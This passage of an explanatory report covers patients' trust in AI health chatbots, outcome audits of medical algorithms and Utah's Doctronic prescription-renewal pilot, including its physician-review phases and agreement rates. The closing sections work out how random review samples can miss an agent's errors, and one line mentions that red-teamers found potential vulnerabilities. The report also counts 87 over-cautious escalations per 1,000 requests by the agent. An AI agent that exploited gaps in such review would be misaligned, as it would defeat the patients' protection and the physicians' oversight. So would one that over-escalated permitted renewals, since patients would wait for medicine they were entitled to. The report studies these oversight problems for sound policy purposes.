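| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.48 |

The inaccurate answers may have convinced people because they were clear. Readers understood them better than the doctors' answers, although the two sets did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard measure of reading ease. Some of the doctors' replies were hastily written, and much of one repeated the patient's question.

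The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of over-trust than the paper's title suggests. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that the graders had mostly marked "maybe". It is more worrying that people called GPT-3's better and worse answers valid almost equally often.

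People did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. They judged ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot answers about common symptoms. On average, about 75% rated an accurate answer as accurate, and 23% rated an inaccurate one as accurate. The most widely accepted error, which 36% believed, was that a headache with disturbed vision came from eye strain or dehydration. Only 11% accepted the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. An everyday cause with harmless-sounding advice seems easier to believe than a sweeping reassurance.

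The gap between the two studies matters for safety. Suppose an agent's advice is right 90% of the time. If patients accept right and wrong advice at the rates in Shekar's study, 9% of the advice they accept is wrong, barely less than the 10% they were given. At the rates in the later survey, the figure is 3%. But Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI to write inaccurate answers, and classified the results themselves without a clinician. GPT-3's errors in Shekar's study came from attempts to answer correctly, as would most errors that reach patients.

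A persuasive argument can make errors harder to reject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested language models that argued for true or false answers to science questions. The models were very persuasive even when the answer was false, and the preregistered tests found no advantage for true answers. Participants relied more on an assistant that had been helpful before, and their ratings of the assistants broadly matched how helpful each had been. Some participants may therefore have been persuaded by an assistant they had reason to doubt.

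*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they often do with clinicians. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. In another study it cites, people who saw a single explanation found it equally trustworthy whether or not it was faithful.

High trust is therefore not evidence that trust is warranted. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Most of them, however, cannot check it. Ruth would probably have given her renewal five stars, because it was quick and polite and everything on her screen was true. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose a better test, which is whether patients' trust falls when the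 operator makes the agent worse.

### Labels and warnings

Telling patients that they are dealing with AI respects their wish to know, but it may not help them judge a particular answer. In another of Shekar's experiments, 100 people each saw one label that attributed all the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor assisted by AI. They trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more under the "doctor" label than under either of the others. The label made no significant difference to their trust in the inaccurate answers, though with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Honestly labeling the answers as AI seems to have reduced trust in the accurate ones somewhat without making people more wary of the inaccurate ones.

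General warnings have a similar weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks of asking language models about health lowered people's trust but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the answers. Disclaimers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Tentative wording also had little effect. Participants rated every accurate answer as sounding more confident than every inaccurate one, regardless of the intended tone.

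Warnings can work in some settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI, and a warning reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Unlike the students, who could look at each sample themselves, Ruth has nothing comparable to look at, so a warning has to tell her what to check.

### An explanation Ruth could use

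A useful explanation for a patient would state what the agent decided, which facts the decision rested on, and what would have changed it. It would also tell her how to reach a person and how to complain. For an agent with a known blind spot, it should say what the agent could not see. Ruth's could read:

> Our automated service, not a doctor, renewed your lisinopril today because your dose has been the same for two years and you told us you take no drugs that interact with it. The service has no access to blood test results, so if you have had a kidney test recently, please ask your doctor about the result. If you had mentioned a painkiller such as ibuprofen, a physician would have reviewed your request first. To speak to a person or make a complaint, call the number on the bottle and ask for Dr Osei, the physician who supervises this service.

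The second sentence matters most for her safety because it gives her a reason to ask about the test she had ten days earlier. The last sentence names a physician, which fits the importance the Danish respondents placed on responsibility.

The message leaves out side effects because reporting dizziness hardly changed the agent's decision in the invented test described earlier. Naming them as a reason would make the message more plausible but less faithful. The operator could truthfully add them only after fixing the agent. Even the sentence about ibuprofen is slightly too strong, since the agent still renewed the prescription in one of 20 runs.

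An operator could test whether such a message works by randomly assigning patients to the old message or the new one, then counting how many of those with a recent abnormal test contact a doctor.

### Letting patients ask for more

Some patients will want more than four sentences. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants*, Kaars Sijpesteijn (2026) tested three interfaces for a health assistant with 11 participants. The interfaces ranged from short text summaries to detailed interactive charts. Participants sometimes called the complex version the most trustworthy in theory, but they preferred clear next steps, a brief reason in plain language, and detailed evidence only on request.

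The thesis turns this into four layers: the outcome and next steps, a brief explanation, the sources behind it, and the full evidence. A component called the Question Moderator chooses how much to show at first, depending on what the patient asks and how anxious she seems. The 11 participants tested the three earlier interfaces, so their responses do not show whether adjusting the amount of detail this way helps.

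*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* reports a larger test of an app that rewrites medical notes for different readers, such as adults, teenagers or children. The 54 participants preferred the app's version in 70% of 270 comparisons and the original in 21%. They answered 98.1% of factual questions about the notes correctly. Preference was weakest for a migraine note written for a teenager and strongest for an adult's note about symptoms after COVID. The app explains what a clinician wrote, which is easier than explaining why an agent acted.

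Adjusting an explanation to a patient's mood can hide information the patient needs. In the Delft study, immediate reassurance was among the strongest predictors of whether people intended to use the assistant, so a designer who wants more users has a reason to put reassurance first. An anxious patient might then see only that her renewal had gone through. The sentence about blood tests would have to stay in the first layer, because Ruth would not know to look for it in a deeper one.

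## Audits of systems in use and the Utah prescription pilots

Researchers found two of the best-known faults in medical software by comparing its outputs with patients' records, without any explanation from the software. In Utah, physicians and state officials are checking AI agents that handle real prescriptions. They mostly review the agents' decisions rather than what happens to patients afterwards.

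### Two audits that compared outputs with outcomes

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital they studied automatically put forward patients in the top 3%. Although race was not an input, Black patients at that cutoff had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

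The developers trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among equally ill patients, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to care, so their scores were lower. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

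A faithful explanation of a score could easily have left this fault undetected. It would have listed the diagnoses and past bills that raised a patient's predicted costs, and a doctor would probably have found the list sensible. The auditors used the scores, the data behind them, and records of patients' illnesses and costs. They were able to find the cause because they also knew what the algorithm was trained to predict.

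The developer confirmed the result on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This version reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, about the findings. In 2024 a federal rule required health care organisations to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

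In the second audit, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis alert from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, by comparing its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the alert missed 1,709 of them (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

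Wong and colleagues could measure the model's failures from its stored scores and the hospital's records without inspecting the model, but they could not establish the causes this way. Epic disputed the findings. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Both audits included patients the software had not flagged. If Wong and colleagues had reviewed only the alerts, they would have seen many false alarms but none of the 1,709 missed cases. Outcome audits are slow, however, and the software had already affected many patients by the time these two were published.

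### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can sign an agreement with a company that suspends a state rule for it for a limited time. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, signed such an agreement in October 2025 and launched its prescription renewal service in January 2026. The terms are public in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title.

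Doctronic's agent works much like the one in Ruth's case. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the pill bottle or label, and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that supplies prescription histories. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and laboratory tests. If the case fits clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

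Lisinopril is on the agent's list of about 190 drugs, so Ruth could have used the service. The question about laboratory tests might have helped her, but only if she knew her result and mentioned it.

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders are among the study's authors. The study is weak evidence about renewals because deciding how to treat a new complaint is different from deciding whether to renew a drug the patient has taken for years.

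Before the agent discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient:

- the company's name and contact details;
- that she is dealing with generative AI;
- how the company will use and share her data;
- how to complain to the state.

Doctronic must also send the office a monthly report. It gives the number of requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It also includes complaints, redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, and any harm from a renewal that the company learns of. The report would omit a case in which a patient's kidneys failed months later and nobody connected this with the renewal.

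The agent must escalate cases that are clinically complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician.

The proposal also includes logging "every decision point" and making the logs available for review, to give "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". This is a strong commitment to auditability, but the agreement does not list what a good record should contain, such as model versions and the exact data returned. It also does not set a retention period or require protection against later edits. Logs alone would also not show what caused the agent's decision.

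Patients have a weaker claim to records than the state does. Utah's telehealth law normally requires a provider to create and keep a patient's medical records and make them available to her, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty. Ruth could not use that law to get the agent's log, though she might have a right to some records under federal privacy law if it covers the company.

The agreement gives patients no right to reasons for a refusal. If the agent cannot verify a prescription, it tells the patient it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support. If the problem is clinical, the case goes to a physician. This referral may be more useful to her than a reason, but it does not tell her what the agent found or whether it relied on a wrong fact. By contrast, a lender that refuses someone a credit card must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant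 how to get them.

Responsibility is also less clear than the state's public account suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as unchanged. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain conduct rules against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber for the agent's renewals. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, including the right to sue.

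### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the agent sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of the first phase differ because the state changed the rule. Under the original terms, the 250 cases covered all drugs together. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every one.

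Later pilots have numerical thresholds that the Doctronic agreement lacks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the thresholds for Legion Health, whose agent renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's agent writes first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the numbers of patients for that pilot, and the state gives the threshold.

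| Pilot | Physician reviews before sending | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 cases | Over 98%, then 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

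Outsiders can check whether companies meet these thresholds. But when a company employs the reviewers, the thresholds also give it a reason to prefer reviewers who agree with its agent.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April to recommend immediately suspending the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep refilling without reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

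The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have made such a recommendation in a public meeting.

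The state's main answer was sound for the first phase but did not settle the objection to later phases, in which a renewal can reach the pharmacy before a physician sees it. In its own letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review but opposed letting AI approve renewals without a physician's involvement at the time of approval. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly warned that human review would become episodic.

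In practice, refills often fall short of the board's description. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy observes in its May memo that covering clinicians frequently approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests. Running out of medicine can also harm patients. The office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their drugs as prescribed, and that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

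These figures show why easier renewals could help, but not how many deaths this agent would prevent. Cost, side effects and forgetfulness also stop people from taking their drugs. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had postponed most measurements of them to later phases.

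The dispute led to closer cooperation. The office and the board now have a joint working group, which discusses new proposals before the state approves them.

### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Fierce Healthcare gives the physicians' verdicts on both groups, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

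| Agent's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, but second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician called it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians accepted 97%. For every 1,000 requests, the agent acting alone would have sent out 65 renewals that the first physician wanted to know more about. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the missing information included confirmatory laboratory results, which Ruth's physician would have needed.

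The 97% agreement rate is inflated because only the disputed cases went to a second physician, whose review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 655 undisputed renewals and questioned 9% of them, the share that the first physicians questioned in the whole group, both physicians would have accepted 596 of the 720 renewals, or 83%.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and they had an interest in the pilot's success. Even independent reviewers often follow wrong advice from software. The physicians also judged the renewals on the information the agent had gathered. A reviewer who saw only Ruth's answers and prescription history would have had good reason to approve her renewal, and the state would have counted the case as an agreement.

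The sample was also small. If the results covered 250 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the state medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair comparison, since no agent could match every physician when physicians disagree. But two physicians can agree because they are missing the same fact, and an agent that matched them would miss it too.

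Doctronic's agent would have failed Legion's 98% threshold whether the state counted only the first physician's verdict or accepted either physician's approval. The comparison is approximate because the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

Safety reports were reassuring but limited. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its agent and physicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the agent found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that these were unlikely to harm typical users and that firm limits prevented the agent from supplying controlled drugs.

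The 87 overly cautious escalations create pressure to loosen the agent's rules. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the agent to approve more renewals. The state called the caution "appropriate and welcome" and was in no hurry to reduce it. Loosening the rules could also let the agent renew some of the 193 cases that physicians did want to see without a physician's review. To avoid this, developers would need to know what distinguishes the two groups, and a faithful account of why the agent escalated each case would help.

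### What the state changed

In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to a patient's health record a condition of renewal. It feared that this would exclude patients without a regular doctor, who might benefit most, so it recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment. Doctronic would record the reason if a patient declined both.

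The office argues in part that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list. The memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and to blood pressure drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. The list includes both metformin and lisinopril, which is one of those blood pressure drugs.

The memo also proposed safeguards for some higher-risk drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and need current lab results on file. Within 30 days of the first refill, patients on chlorthalidone, another blood pressure drug, would need a basic blood panel, which normally includes a measure of kidney function. The memo proposed no such requirement for lisinopril, so the new safeguards would not have caught Ruth's problem.

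The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list. Its slides for the medical board also report better requirements for health records and continuity of care, revised liability terms, and outside validation of the company's data. The slides and Fierce Healthcare report that an independent review had begun. The review's findings will matter more than the company's percentages, especially if the reviewers can obtain information that the agent did not collect.

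In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026), a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, expected the pilot to become one of the first large-scale uses of an autonomous agent in medicine. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to a tool after approval without the same scrutiny. The state has since listed Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. The per-group rule reduces one form of this risk, because good results with one group of drugs no longer let the agent act alone with another.

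### The October 2026 pilots

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Its initial 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and the state had to approve any extension. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots.

By then the state had gone beyond renewals. Nolla Health's agent can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels. It uses photos of the patient's face and structured clinical information, and the company says it can choose only from preapproved treatments. Fixed rules block or escalate cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits make the agent's permitted choices much easier to check than those of an open-ended chatbot, though how it interprets the photos may still be opaque.

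According to ASCO AI in Oncology, one physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients, and daily reviews follow in the second stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter first stage, with two independent physicians, followed by weekly reviews. Under weekly reviews, a wrong prescription could go unnoticed for a week instead of a day.

Two more pilots had approval but had not started by 8 October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. The state had also asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 further proposals.

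The newer terms reflect some of the earlier criticism. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the agent's outputs. It also allows Nolla to share de-identified records of individual patients with state-vetted auditors. Any severe injury or critical failure in one of the new care pilots must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

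The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah Enhances Pro-Human AI Initiative with New Healthcare Pillar* announced partnerships with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots. The office says these evaluators check decision logs and stress-test the agents' safety limits. This addresses the lack of independence in Doctronic's early results. However, removing patients' identities could make it harder to link a decision to a later hospital admission, unless someone keeps a secure code linking the two.

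Federal regulators could still intervene, since state waivers do not affect device law. The Associated Press reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case.

### What reviews and samples can detect

Even if none of the 250 renewals in the first phase caused harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. If a fraction p of renewals caused harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without harm, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.24%, or 2 to 3 per 1,000.

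This calculation also shows why the change to the 250-case rule was important. Suppose the first 250 renewals were spread evenly over ten groups of drugs. Each group would have only 25 cases, and even if none led to harm, the true rate of harm in a group could be as high as 11%. With 250 cases per group and no harm, that upper limit falls to 1.2%.

In the first phase, physicians can stop unsafe renewals before patients take the medication, so an absence of harm is evidence of how safe the agent and physician are together. To judge how safe the agent would be alone, the state should count the renewals that physicians stopped and assess how many would have been dangerous.

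Sampling is weaker still when errors are rare. Suppose the agent makes ten serious errors in a month and physicians review a random 10% of its renewals. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 5% sample, which the Doctronic agreement also allows, it is about 60%. The agent would have to make 29 errors for a 10% sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and 59 errors for a 5% sample.

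These figures assume that a physician who reviews a bad renewal always recognises it. If she recognises only half of the bad renewals she reviews, a 10% sample performs like a 5% one, and the chance of missing all ten rises from 35% to 60%.

The state could make better use of the same number of reviews by choosing some cases according to risk, such as those of older patients taking drugs that can affect the kidneys. It would still need a random sample to detect problems nobody had anticipated. Once reviewers find an error, a good log lets them search for every similar case. If they learned that Ruth's agent had renewed lisinopril without a kidney test, they could find and contact every other patient whose lisinopril was renewed without one.

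More reviews would not fix a gap in the data, such as Ruth's missing kidney test. Auditors could find such cases by linking renewals to laboratory results, hospital admissions and deaths, much as Obermeyer and Wong linked scores to patients' records. They should compare these patients with similar patients who renewed through a doctor's office, because some people on blood pressure drugs develop kidney disease no matter who renews their prescriptions.

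A study of that kind needs many patients. Suppose 1% of patients who renew through a doctor are admitted to hospital with a related problem within six months, and the agent doubles the rate to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Doctronic's first two phases, as originally designed, covered 1,250 patients. The state could finish both phases without good evidence of whether the agent causes this much harm. To find out, it would have to keep measuring outcomes after physicians had stopped reviewing every case.

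### How much autonomy agents have in practice

Utah's agents have been less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. TechTarget described Doctronic's agent as renewing prescriptions autonomously at a time when a physician had to approve each one. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work".

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, the Stanford interview study from February 2026, found a similar gap elsewhere. It draws on conversations with 20 people who develop, introduce or use healthcare agents. Companies promoted their agents as able to act alone, but in practice the agents worked under near-total human oversight. The study attributes this to concerns about safety, regulation and liability, which made autonomous clinical reasoning unworkable where the stakes were high. It also criticises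 evaluations that focus on technical benchmarks and neglect how an agent affects safety once people work with it.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common each arrangement is, and the study came out only weeks after Utah's first pilot began. The study's account still matched Doctronic's position seven months after launch. But in Nolla's second stage, an agent would send patients their first prescription for a drug before any physician had looked at the case.
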